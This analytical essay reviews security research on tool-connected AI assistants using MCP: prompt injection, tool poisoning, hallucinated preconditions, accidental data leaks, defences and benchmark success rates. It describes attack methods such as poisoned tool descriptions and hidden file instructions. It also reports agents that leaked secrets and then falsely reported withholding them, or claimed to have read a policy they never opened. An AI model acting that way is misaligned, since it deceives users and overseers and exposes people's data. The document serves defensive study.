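In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of research on MCP, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) argue that connecting a model to tools blurs the usual distinction between security, which protects against attackers, and safety, which protects against unintended behavior. In a connected system, a failure of one kind can lead to the other. An attacker's document might cause the model to delete a database by making the deletion appear authorized. A model might also hallucinate a tool's parameters and write confidential data to a public log, leaking it without any attack.

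Gaire and colleagues want designers to assess what a model can read and what it can do as a single problem. The advice is sensible, but their examples are hypothetical, and they don't measure how often a failure in one causes a failure in the other. The old distinction between accidents and attacks also remains useful for choosing defenses, because an attacker who fails will try again with better wording, while a model's accidental errors don't adapt. A check that stops every accident seen so far may therefore do poorly against someone who studies it.

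In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied agents that choose actions after reading screenshots, web pages and documents. Every consequential action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold for the action to be right. Paying Hartley Joinery, for example, requires that the firm owes the money and that the bank account belongs to the joiner. They call a fact "action-critical" if changing it, while the user's instruction and the rules stay the same, would change whether the correct decision is to allow the action, ask the user or block it.

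Hallucination-to-action conversion occurs when an unsupported claim that the model has made or accepted stands in for one of these preconditions, or hides that it is missing, and so changes what the agent does. If the model misreads one digit of the account number and the payment goes through, a reading error has become a transfer to a stranger. The measure is a simple fraction:

conversion rate = unsupported critical claims that reach unsafe execution ÷ all unsupported critical claims

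An attacker can exploit this without giving the model an instruction. For example, a web page might look like the supplier's official site, and the model would mistake it for the real one. Unlike an injected instruction, such a page contains no hidden command for a filter to find.

### A gate that demands independent evidence

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose lets the model suggest an action but ignores whatever the model says in its favor:

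1. The model proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. A fixed list for that type of action names the facts that must hold. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the content must reflect what the user wanted, and the user must have permitted any attachment.
3. Separate programs look for each fact in the original material. They read the code of the web page, the text visible in the image, and the description that the page provides for screen readers. For each fact they can confirm, they issue a certificate recording its source, the program's confidence and how far to trust the source.
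4. A gate with fixed rules allows the action only if every fact on the list has an adequate certificate. If evidence is missing but the action is reversible, it asks the user, and otherwise it blocks.

A certificate can prove that a document contains the words "Pay Vendor A" and still label the document as untrusted, in which case the gate is not authorized to act on those words.

The design can fail in three ways, and the researchers add up the chances of each to get a limit on the risk. The list may omit a necessary fact, a programming fault may let an action bypass the gate, or a checking program may certify something false:

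chance of a wrongly allowed action ≤ δ(list) + δ(bypass) + Σ ε(fact)

The last term adds up the chance of a false certificate for each unsupported fact. With made-up probabilities of 2% for an incomplete list, 0.5% for a bypass, and 1% for a false certificate on each of two unsupported facts, the limit would be 4.5%.

Zhang and colleagues measured the conversion rate on 500 tasks from six existing benchmarks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the planning model. They found 1,103 claims that were action-critical and unsupported.

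| Agent | Unsupported critical claims that reached unsafe execution | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1,103 of 1,103 | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 547 of 1,103 | 49.6% |
| Evidence gate | 0 of 1,103 | 0% |

The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it leaves out every claim that had support and so doesn't measure how often agents form false beliefs. It shows that nothing stopped the agents from acting on false beliefs, since an agent with no check carries out whatever the model proposes.

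The result of zero also needs careful interpretation, because the 500 tasks are a sample from a larger replay of 7,488 recorded plans in which the researchers assumed that the certificates were correct. The replay therefore tested the gate's rules, but not whether someone could fool the programs that issue the certificates. In a separate test of the full system on 200 tasks, those programs had to gather the evidence themselves. The system blocked all 140 unsafe actions, and all 60 legitimate tasks succeeded. With only 140 unsafe actions tested, the true share that gets through could still be as high as 2.67% at the 95% confidence level. A smaller trial in a live browser also let no unsafe action through, but about one in seven legitimate tasks failed.

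The protection depended heavily on having several kinds of evidence. When the gate consulted only one kind, 40% of the attacks based on a false belief succeeded. Another stress test used a simpler checking program. An attacker who could rename or remove fields in the program's input records got past it in 428 of 600 attempts. Zhang and colleagues regard that attacker as someone who has already broken into the infrastructure. But the operator of a malicious connector server would be in much the same position, since the server decides how to structure its results.

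Across Zhang and colleagues' full set of tasks, safety instructions in the prompt failed to stop 51% of unsafe actions when the danger came from an injected instruction, and 86% when it came from a false belief. They suggest this is because a warning about instructions can't correct a mistaken fact. This is plausible, but all 1,000 false-belief tasks came from a single benchmark, SafeToolBench, which contained no injection tasks, so the gap might partly reflect how its creators wrote the tasks.

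The labels behind the conversion rate are also uncertain. The researchers applied one fixed set of rules and had no people check the results independently. When they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to label 150 of the claims, it agreed 95.3% of the time that a claim was action-critical, but only a third of the time about whether it had support. The researchers attribute the low figure to Claude seeing only the text of the claim and not the certificates.

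Zhang and colleagues tested browsing, email and document tasks, so their results do not measure MCP. Extending the gate to connectors would require a list of necessary facts for every tool. GPT-5.4 wrote such lists for 12 new tools and found 46% of the facts that experts considered necessary. Further testing and an expert's review, which took less than a minute per tool, brought this to 100%. An MCP server already describes each argument, but only the form its value should take. For instance, the description might specify that a bank account number is text without requiring that the account belong to the supplier.

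## How confidential data leaks when nobody attacks

A connected assistant can answer correctly and still disclose something it shouldn't. Suppose the office manager asks it to find an hour next week when a colleague, Dana, can meet Hartley Joinery. The assistant has connectors to the firm's calendar, its personnel system and another company's booking service. The calendar marks Dana as away on Tuesday, so the model opens Dana's personnel record to check. The record confirms the absence, but it also contains Dana's salary, home address and the reason for the absence, an operation.

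The model correctly books Wednesday. But if it adds a note that Dana is having surgery on Tuesday, the booking company and the joiner both learn about the surgery, even though nobody planted an instruction and none of the software had a bug.

### Pasting a secret and fetching one

The manager could have caused part of this leak without a connector by pasting Dana's record into a chatbot and asking the same question. The two cases differ in who controls the data and where it can go.

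| | Pasting into a chatbot | Using connectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to send | The employee | The model, within the limits of the access token |
| How much goes | The text the employee copied | Whatever the tool returns, which may be a whole record |
| Who receives it | The AI provider | The AI provider, and possibly other servers' operators and anyone the tools can message |
| Who can see it happen | The employee | The user, if the application shows each call's inputs and the user reads them |

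The AI provider typically receives the record whether an employee pastes it into the chat or the model retrieves it through a connector. Connectors add a new risk because the model selects the data and can pass it on to others. An employee who pastes a record has the chance to delete the medical details first.

However, connectors don't always expose more data. A calendar tool that returns only free and busy times gives the provider less than an employee who pastes in a whole record to save time. A firm can also limit and log what a connector does, which is hard to do when employees copy and paste.

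### How Dana's record spreads

The manager only needed to know when Dana was free, but the token gave access to the whole record. Some services don't ask developers to request narrower access. Asana, which makes project-management software, tells developers to use the default permissions or omit the permissions field, because MCP apps "don't require specific scopes".

Permissions can also change after a firm has reviewed them. Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту*, reported that a third of connectors for Claude and ChatGPT had changed their permissions within six weeks without warning users. Antipov warns that familiar tools are gaining powers without a new security check, though a change in permissions isn't necessarily an increase.

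Broad access is especially risky when a task goes wrong and the agent looks for another way to finish it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked working passwords. If the agent could have read only the project's own settings, it would have had far less to leak.

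Once Dana's record is in the context that all the servers share, the model can copy parts of it into a call to the booking service, for instance in an optional "background" field. The NSA warns that material can also leak between tasks when a context lasts a long time. Dana's record might still be there an hour later, when the manager asks the assistant to write to the caterer.

In a related case, a developer reported on OpenAI's forum in November that ChatGPT had started an action through one connector and continued it through another without telling the user (AldiPower, 2026, *Security*). The second call carried a one-time confirmation code from the first connector. Both connectors led to the same server, so the code didn't reach a stranger, but it could have if the connectors had belonged to different companies. This is one developer's account of one setup, so it is weak evidence of how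 often such switches happen.

The booking company may also keep the note about Dana in its logs long after the meeting, and the AI provider may keep the conversation. Stored conversations can leak through an ordinary mistake. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the AI service 302.ai left 17.6 million files exposed in online storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files also included business documents. Cybernews, which found the exposure, did not confirm any malicious access. The case didn't depend on MCP, but connectors can add whole records to logs like these.

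The joiner's copy of the note is the hardest to deal with, because the firm can ask the booking company to delete its logs but can't make the joiner forget about the operation.

### Faults at Asana and Microsoft

The best-known accidental leak through an MCP server came from a programming error. Asana released its server on May 1, 2025 and found on June 4 that a bug could expose one organization's data, including projects, teams and tasks, to another. The security company UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug appears to have been there from the first release, so the exposure probably lasted about five weeks.

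Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. On June 16 it notified every customer with a user who had connected through the server. Lyons reported in The Register that Asana's incident report didn't explain the coding error. There was no sign that an attacker had used the bug or that anyone had viewed another customer's data.

Any shared online service must keep its customers' data apart, and Asana could have made the same mistake in an ordinary website. But a connector can make the mistake harder to notice, because an assistant might blend a stranger's project into a summary of the week's work, while someone who opened that project on a website would probably see an unfamiliar name at the top of the page.

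Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete any data that wasn't theirs. Fully doing so is difficult because the data might also be in a chat history or in a document the assistant had written.

In early 2026, a safeguard in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat silently stopped working. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from processing them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Copilot still used labeled emails if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on February 3. Microsoft later deployed a fix worldwide, according to GMX.

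The fault affected a widely used assistant, but there is little evidence that it revealed secrets to the wrong people. Microsoft told the BBC that Copilot could return emails that the user had written. TahawulTech reports that a notice about the fault also appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service, which said the emails' contents stayed with their authors and no patient information had been exposed. Still, for at least two weeks, Copilot read some emails that the affected companies had set it not to read.

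### What agents disclosed in tests

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea have tested how often agents leak data during ordinary office work. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) reported the first results in January. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reported a second round in June, with revised tasks and different models.

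The agents used MCP servers for files, databases, email, calendars and other services. A second language model played the user. The researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, some about completing the task correctly and others about protecting data. A language model judged each run against these criteria. Each institute built its own version of the test and gave every model ten attempts at each task. There were 11 tasks and 660 runs in January, and 12 tasks and 720 runs in June.

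The table gives the share of runs that met every safety criterion that applied. The June figures combine the results for all 12 tasks.

| Round and model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| January, A (larger, closed weights) | 57% | 35% |
| January, B (larger, open weights) | 36% | 14% |
| January, C (smaller, open weights) | 14% | 3% |
| June, A (large, closed weights) | 49% | 49% |
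| June, B (large, closed weights) | 81% | 77% |
| June, C (large, open weights) | 46% | 43% |

Both the models and the tasks changed between rounds, so the table doesn't show how fast agents are improving. The institutes don't name the models, which makes it hard to apply the rates to a particular product. But the differences between models are large, and the two institutes' June results on this measure agree closely.

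Most unsafe runs met some of the safety criteria, but one failure may be enough to harm the person whose data leaks. In Singapore's June runs of its own six tasks, model C met 87% of the safety criteria but met all of them in only 55% of runs. Each run had nearly five safety criteria on average, so 55% is about what one would expect if the criteria failed independently (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

One of the June tasks closely resembles booking Dana's meeting. An assistant had to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the last one. The notes also recorded that the assistant's side was considering suing the other company for breach of contract, and the assistant was supposed to remind only its colleagues about that. Unlike a password, this information can't be recognized as secret from its wording alone, so the assistant had to consider who would read each email.

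Baek and colleagues report that agents were good at recognizing obvious secrets, such as passwords, but generally did worse when the right decision depended on context. In a technical-support task, for instance, some agents included a customer's access token in an email to a colleague who didn't need it.

Agents could also do a task correctly and still leak data. In Singapore's runs of a task about a delayed laptop, models A and C met every correctness criterion but never completed a fully safe run. The simulated customer kept asking for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent wasn't allowed to share, so the researchers' label "non-adversarial" doesn't quite fit this task. The migration of software settings to a public repository is a clearer example of a leak without an attack. In Korea's runs, two models met every correctness criterion, but at most 10% of any model's runs were fully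 safe.

Some agents broke rules they had acknowledged. In a refund task, an agent noted privately that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, then sent the customer a message listing them. It later reported that it had not revealed them. In the January round, an agent failed to open the company's data-sharing policy, claimed to have read it, and followed a policy it had made up. A user who relies on an agent's account of what it sent could therefore miss a leak.

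Agents can also send private data to the wrong address by hallucinating. In a task about handing work to new employees, some agents guessed an email address instead of looking it up. For example, they wrote to "angsana.com" when the company's domain was "angsanacapital.com". In real use, a guessed address might belong to someone else.

Confidential data didn't always leak. Model B completed a different onboarding task, which involved offer letters, salaries and personnel records, correctly and safely in all twenty of its June runs.

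The January rates should be read with more caution than the June ones. Human reviewers disagreed with the judging model on 18% of the January safety verdicts they checked, partly because it sometimes counted merely reading sensitive data as a leak. In June, reviewers agreed with at least 95% of the safety verdicts they checked at each institute.

A larger international exercise is less useful for estimating accidental leaks, because its pass rates don't separate leaks from other failures. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) included harmless requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. On the Hindi versions of these tasks, the two models passed 56% and 32% of the time. But an agent also failed if it refused the request or couldn't operate the tool, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed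 in execution.

### Who answers for the data

Dana's details may pass through the systems of the personnel-software company, the AI provider and the booking company. The AI provider's promises about how long it keeps conversations, or whether it trains models on them, cover only its own copy, so a firm that checks only those terms has not checked how the other companies may handle the details. The booking company's terms, which the manager may never have read, govern the copy it receives.

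A company may also leave it to customers to decide whether to connect its services to an assistant. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, describes using MCP clients with its products as "a customer-elected action". It offers its own server as a trusted option and suggests precautions, which it says are not exhaustive.

Responsibility was fairly clear in the Asana case, because the company found a bug in its own code and told its customers. It is less clear in Dana's case. The AI provider's model wrote the note, the booking company stored what it received, and the firm had given the assistant access to both systems, so each of the three could reasonably blame the others.

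### Separating tools and filtering traffic

The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. Tools for public information, such as the weather, can go in one group, and tools that handle health or financial records in a separate group with controlled access. At Dana's firm, a conversation with access to personnel records then couldn't use the outside booking service. The manager would have to look up Dana's availability in one conversation and make the booking in another.

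The agency also advises firms to prefer a local server for private data. If the personnel connector runs on the firm's own machine, its logs stay there too, and no outside connector operator receives the record. However, the host still passes the record to the model, which in many products runs on the AI provider's computers.

Its third measure is to filter outgoing traffic. A proxy, which is a program that relays network requests, can allow connections only to approved addresses. DLP software can also look for confidential content and block it. The measures close different routes:

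| Route | Grouping tools | Local server | Outgoing filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token opens more than the task needs | No | No | No |
| The model copies private text into a call to an outside server | Yes, if that server is in another group | Only if the receiving tool can run locally without sending data out | Yes for unapproved addresses, sometimes for approved ones |
| Servers share one context | Between groups, but not within one | No | No |
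| An outside company keeps logs | Only for companies kept out of the group | For the server's logs, but not the AI provider's | Only if it blocks the data first |
| The model tells the wrong person | Only if the group has no way to message them | No | Only if it recognizes the content or blocks the recipient |

Grouping helps Dana the most, but the firm loses some of the convenience it installed connectors for. The groups also need updating as connectors change. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that someone later adapts to handle sensitive data about people at a location. If connectors change their permissions as often as Antipov reports, a grouping could be out of date within months.

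Like GitHub's scan for secrets, such filters can miss confidential details in ordinary prose, such as a sentence about a colleague's operation. The booking service would also be on the approved list, because the firm uses it. A filter on the firm's network can't inspect a call that goes directly from the AI provider's data center to a remote connector. The Copilot fault also shows that a DLP policy can be in place without working.

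The NSA also wants firms to log every tool call with its exact inputs so they can investigate leaks. Those logs would contain the note about Dana's operation too, so the firm would need to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

None of these measures limits what the personnel server returns. If the server offered a tool that returned only whether Dana was available on a given day, the model could still book Wednesday without reading about the operation.

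## How much the protocol adds to the success of attacks

Prompt injection works without MCP, as the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot showed, but it might work better with MCP. People who blame the model and people who blame the protocol disagree about how much better. Redesigning the protocol would achieve little if attacks succeed equally often without it, but its maintainers would have a lot to fix if it doubled the success rate.

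To measure how much the protocol adds, a researcher would give one model the same task and the same hostile text, both with tools connected through MCP and with the same tools connected directly, for example by function calling. The host application would also have to stay the same, since one application may stop an attack that another lets through. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal.

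The researcher should also record what the model receives in each version. If it receives exactly the same text in both, it will respond the same way, apart from random variation. A protocol can therefore raise the success rate only by changing that text or what happens to the model's output.

### The comparison by Maloyan and Namiot

Maloyan and Namiot ran an experiment of this kind to support their criticism of MCP's design. They used 847 attack scenarios, adapting 710 from two existing collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and writing 137 aimed at sampling or at setups with several servers. They wrapped the tools from those collections in MCP servers and, for comparison, let the model call equivalent tools directly. They kept the hostile text and the prompting the same in both versions and slowed the direct calls to match MCP's speed. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1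 70B, all from 2024.

| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 points |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 points |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 points |

Attacks through sampling, which the maintainers are retiring, succeeded 67.2% of the time, but they have no equivalent without MCP.

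The paper's main claim is that MCP amplifies attack success by "23–41%". That range leaves out the smallest difference in the table, and its figures are percentage points, not percentages. In relative terms, attacks through a resource succeeded about one and a half times as often with MCP, and attacks that spread between servers succeeded about three times as often.

The largest difference is the hardest to interpret. Maloyan and Namiot attribute it to the lack of boundaries between MCP servers. But an ordinary application that puts results from several services into one context has no boundaries either, and they don't explain whether their version without MCP kept its tools apart. If it did, the experiment measured the effect of isolation, which a developer could add or omit with or without MCP. Isolating the servers by forbidding any flow of data between them cut the success rate in their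 tests from 61.3% to 8.7%, but the agent then completed only 61.8% of its tasks, down from 94.2%.

The two smaller differences are also unexplained, because the researchers don't identify what changed in the model's context when they switched to MCP. They give no margins of error and don't break the comparison down by model. So the results give reason to suspect that MCP makes attacks easier, but they don't show which part of it is responsible.

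No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), presents the same data but corrects the overall success rate with MCP from the paper's 52.8% to 53.7%, the average of the three rows above.

### An earlier study that favored MCP

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) compared MCP with function calling in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, using 3,250 attack scenarios and seven models. Overall, 62.59% of attacks succeeded with MCP, compared with 73.5% with function calling.

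The overall figures combine opposite results. Attacks on the surrounding software, such as tampering with a tool's arguments, succeeded 57% of the time with MCP and 87.98% with function calling. Attacks on the model succeeded more often with MCP, at 68.28% compared with 59% for function calling.

Gasmi and colleagues attribute the first result to MCP's separation of the application from the server that runs the tools. With function calling, an attacker who could intercept the application's requests could alter the tools directly, whereas with MCP the attacker had to break into the server to do similar damage. That protection depends on the server being trustworthy. Maloyan and Namiot let the attacker control a server from the start, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies.

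Both studies found that attacks against the model succeeded more often with MCP, by about 9 points in one study and 17 in the most comparable row of the other. The 9-point gap is doubtful because Gasmi and colleagues report inconsistent figures. For simple attacks of all kinds, they give success rates of 56% with function calling and 60% with MCP in one passage, but 45.3% and 38.7% in another, so function calling is safer by the first pair of figures and MCP by the second.

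Neither study shows whether MCP leads programmers to make more mistakes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which analyzes flaws in MCP servers and clients, finds many injection and access-control errors but does not show whether other ways of connecting tools produce the same pattern.

### Seven applications and four poisoned tools

Measuring the host's contribution requires a different experiment, one that runs the same model with the same hostile server in several applications. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues (not the Huang team that studied file-reading flaws) report a November 2025 test that came close to this. They connected seven applications to a server with poisoned tool descriptions, written to make the model do one of four things: read files containing credentials, log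 the user's other tool calls, display a link that hid its destination, or download and run a script.

An application was rated "unsafe" if the attack succeeded undetected, "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "safe" if the application prevented it.

| Application | Model | Read files | Log calls | Hidden link | Run script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
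| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| LangFlow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Its default mix | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

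Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the same model produced different results in different clients. Their list of models doesn't support such a strong claim. Only three clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, and no attack fully succeeded in any of them. One attack partly succeeded in each, and it was a different attack each time. Cursor did far worse, but it also used other models, so its failures could come from the client, the models or both.

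Much of the protection the researchers observed came from the model. They credit refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for blocking the file-reading attack in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue. Five of the seven applications passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them, and the other two checked them only partially.

The hidden link is the clearest example of the host application affecting an attack's outcome. In Continue, the model created the link, but the user could see the real address by hovering over it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that the model couldn't create such a link. Those two applications would therefore have been rated safe even if the model had followed the attacker's instructions.

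The "unsafe" ratings for running a script should be read with some caution. Cursor and Cline ran it "when explicitly instructed", which suggests that the tester had to request the download. An attack that needs such a request is weaker than one that needs only the poisoned description.

Four attacks are also little evidence for ranking products. The paper recommends Claude Desktop or Cline for security-sensitive work, but a companion paper that also reviews published vulnerability reports, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), rates Cline as high risk.

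### From MCPTox to COPEX

MCPTox, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2025, was the first large test of tool poisoning. According to a summary by Huang and colleagues, the test used 1,312 malicious cases written for 353 real tools on 45 live servers, and covered 20 models. The attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, 72.8% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time, so when attacks failed, it was rarely because the model had recognized and refused them.

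*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, is better suited to separating the model's effect from that of the rest of the system. It used one agent with 16 MCP servers and changed only the model that chose the tools. It ran five scenarios for each of 25 types of attack, three times each, for 375 trials per model and 3,375 in total.

The average success rate across nine models was 64.4%, with Claude Opus 4.7 lowest at 44.3% and Grok 4.3 highest at 81.6%. Individual attacks varied much more:

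| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a file | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Tool description that alters the user's inputs | 0% | 66.7% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Tool description that demands needless calls | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tool that changes after gaining trust | 0% | 53.3% | 80% | 86.7% |
| Connection redirected to the attacker | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

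In the last attack, the attacker redirects an internet address so that the client's messages go to a different machine, a change that is not visible to the model. This attack and the attack on a client with a programming flaw succeeded every time, whichever model was in use. Together they account for 8 points of every model's average. Without them, the average would be about 39% for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 80% for Grok 4.3, so the gap between models would be slightly wider.

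Each percentage in the table comes from only five scenarios run three times, so 0% doesn't mean that a model is immune. The average success rate on six attacks also varied with the scoring method, from 76.7% when a program checked the records for specific events to 83.3% when a language model judged the outcome. The benchmark's "tool poisoning" category covers faked validation results instead of hostile descriptions, so its 26.7% average can't be compared with MCPTox's figures.

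In COPEX, Birhan and colleagues also changed how the host worked by having four models write a critique of their progress before each step. The average success rate on six attacks fell from 85.0% to 81.7%. When they repeated the comparison four times, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved consistently.

Every trial used MCP, so COPEX can't show whether the same attacks would fail without it.

### The origin of the 78.3% figure

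According to a much-repeated statistic, connecting five MCP servers to an agent produces a 78.3% attack success rate. In November 2026, Dhamsania credited it to Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, and linked to a blog post by another security company, Cycode. But the summary of a Unit 42 article on attacks through sampling contains no success rate.

The number appears in the January 2026 paper by Maloyan and Namiot. They cite Unit 42 for its work on sampling, which may be why the number was wrongly credited to Unit 42.

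The tests used different numbers of servers, always with one under the attacker's control. The success rate was 47.8% when the hostile server was alone, 58.4% with two servers in total, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The 78.3% figure is therefore the chance that an attack succeeds when one of five connected servers is hostile, not the chance that someone with five servers suffers an attack.

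The increase is plausible, because each honest server gives the hostile one more tools to misuse. But the researchers had only four honest servers, for files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, so the effect of the number of servers is hard to separate from the effect of what each one does. Adding Slack, for example, gives an attacker a way to send data out. The researchers also report no equivalent test without MCP, and an application with many directly connected tools might become easier to attack in the same way.

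*Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied what it calls parasitic toolchain attacks, in which an attacker gets the model to chain together tools that are harmless individually. The number of possible chains grows much faster than the number of tools. Five tools can form 60 sequences of three, and twenty can form 6,840. Most would be useless to an attacker, but there are too many to review by hand.

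### The chance of connecting a hostile server

More servers also make it likelier that at least one is hostile. If each has a probability p of carrying hostile content, the chance that at least one of n servers does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 2%. The chance is then about 10% with five servers (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096) and about 33% with twenty (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.332).

Multiplying the first result by Maloyan and Namiot's 78.3% gives a chance of about 7.5% that a person with five servers has a hostile one and that a given attack from it succeeds. This is roughly a tenth of the figure in the headlines, although a hostile server can attack more than once.

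The formula assumes that servers turn hostile independently. In practice, several may come from one publisher or share a software package, and an attacker who takes over the publisher's account could corrupt them all. If twenty servers could only turn hostile together, the chance of having at least one hostile server would stay at 2%, but in that case all twenty would be hostile. If no two could be hostile at once, the chance would be 40%.

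### Model, host and protocol

The evidence is strongest for the model's effect on attack success. In COPEX, replacing one model with another while keeping the host and protocol fixed changed the overall success rate by as much as 37 percentage points, and some attacks went from never working to always working.

The host application's effect is harder to measure because its safeguards matter only when the model follows malicious instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of the attacks that Huang and colleagues tried, so the three host applications had few left to block. They might have differed far more with a weaker model. The hidden link shows that a host can limit the harm even after the model follows the attacker's instructions.

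The two comparisons suggest that the protocol raises the success rate of attacks aimed at the model by very roughly 9 to 17 points, but they used models that are now old. The 41.6-point increase for attacks between servers may be due more to the lack of isolation than to MCP.

How much the protocol adds also depends on the model. In COPEX's MCP setup, Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the instruction hidden in a file, so MCP added no successful attacks in those scenarios. GPT-5.5 followed it every time, but that result alone doesn't show whether MCP made the difference, because the model might have done the same through function calling.

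Rerunning COPEX's scenarios with directly connected tools would help show how much the protocol adds to the success of attacks. The main test cost $59.75 in fees for the seven commercially hosted models, so most of the expense would come from rebuilding the tools.

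## Whether models can be made safe against instructions hidden in data

The wide gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in COPEX suggests that developers could deal with a hostile note on Hartley Joinery's invoice by continuing to train models, and filtering what they read, until such notes almost never work. Alternatively, developers could assume that some note will eventually work and build the assistant so that a model that follows it can't do much damage.

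Developers can train a model so that attacks rarely succeed, and also limit what it can do so that an attack that does succeed causes no serious harm. A firm with good limits doesn't need to know exactly how often attacks on its model will succeed.

### Training a model on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and use the results to train it. OpenAI automates this with an attacking model called GPT-Red. In a typical round, the attacker plants an instruction in a web page or tool result, which the target model reads while working on an ordinary task. A grader checks what the target did, and training makes good responses more likely. The attacker can keep looking for new weaknesses as the old ones disappear.

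The grader has to reward the model for finishing the task as well as for resisting the attack. If it rewarded only resistance, the model might learn to ignore every instruction in a document, including the ones the user wants it to follow.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model released in September, reports that the share of attacks that failed in OpenAI's own test of indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests, one of them called "Connectors", because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

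The new test may make the model look safer than it is, because both the test and the training used GPT-Red. For its tests of jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful help, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of the training data. It mentions no such precaution for the injection test. Outside tests are therefore more informative, and Astra did noticeably worse on one of them.

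### Injection rates in recent tests

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, provided the outside test. It used 1,810 attacks selected from contests held in early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The attacks contained hidden instructions to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

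The table also includes results for Anthropic's models. VentureBeat took the Claude Opus 4.6 results from Anthropic's February 2026 safety report, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took the Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 results from a report published in June.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
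| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's mixed test | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's mixed test | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |

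When an older and a newer model were given the same test, attacks succeeded against the newer one between a third and a fifth as often. This is fast progress, but the change since 2025 is harder to measure because the tests have changed too. MCPTox, for instance, tested hostile tool descriptions rather than instructions in a file or a web page.

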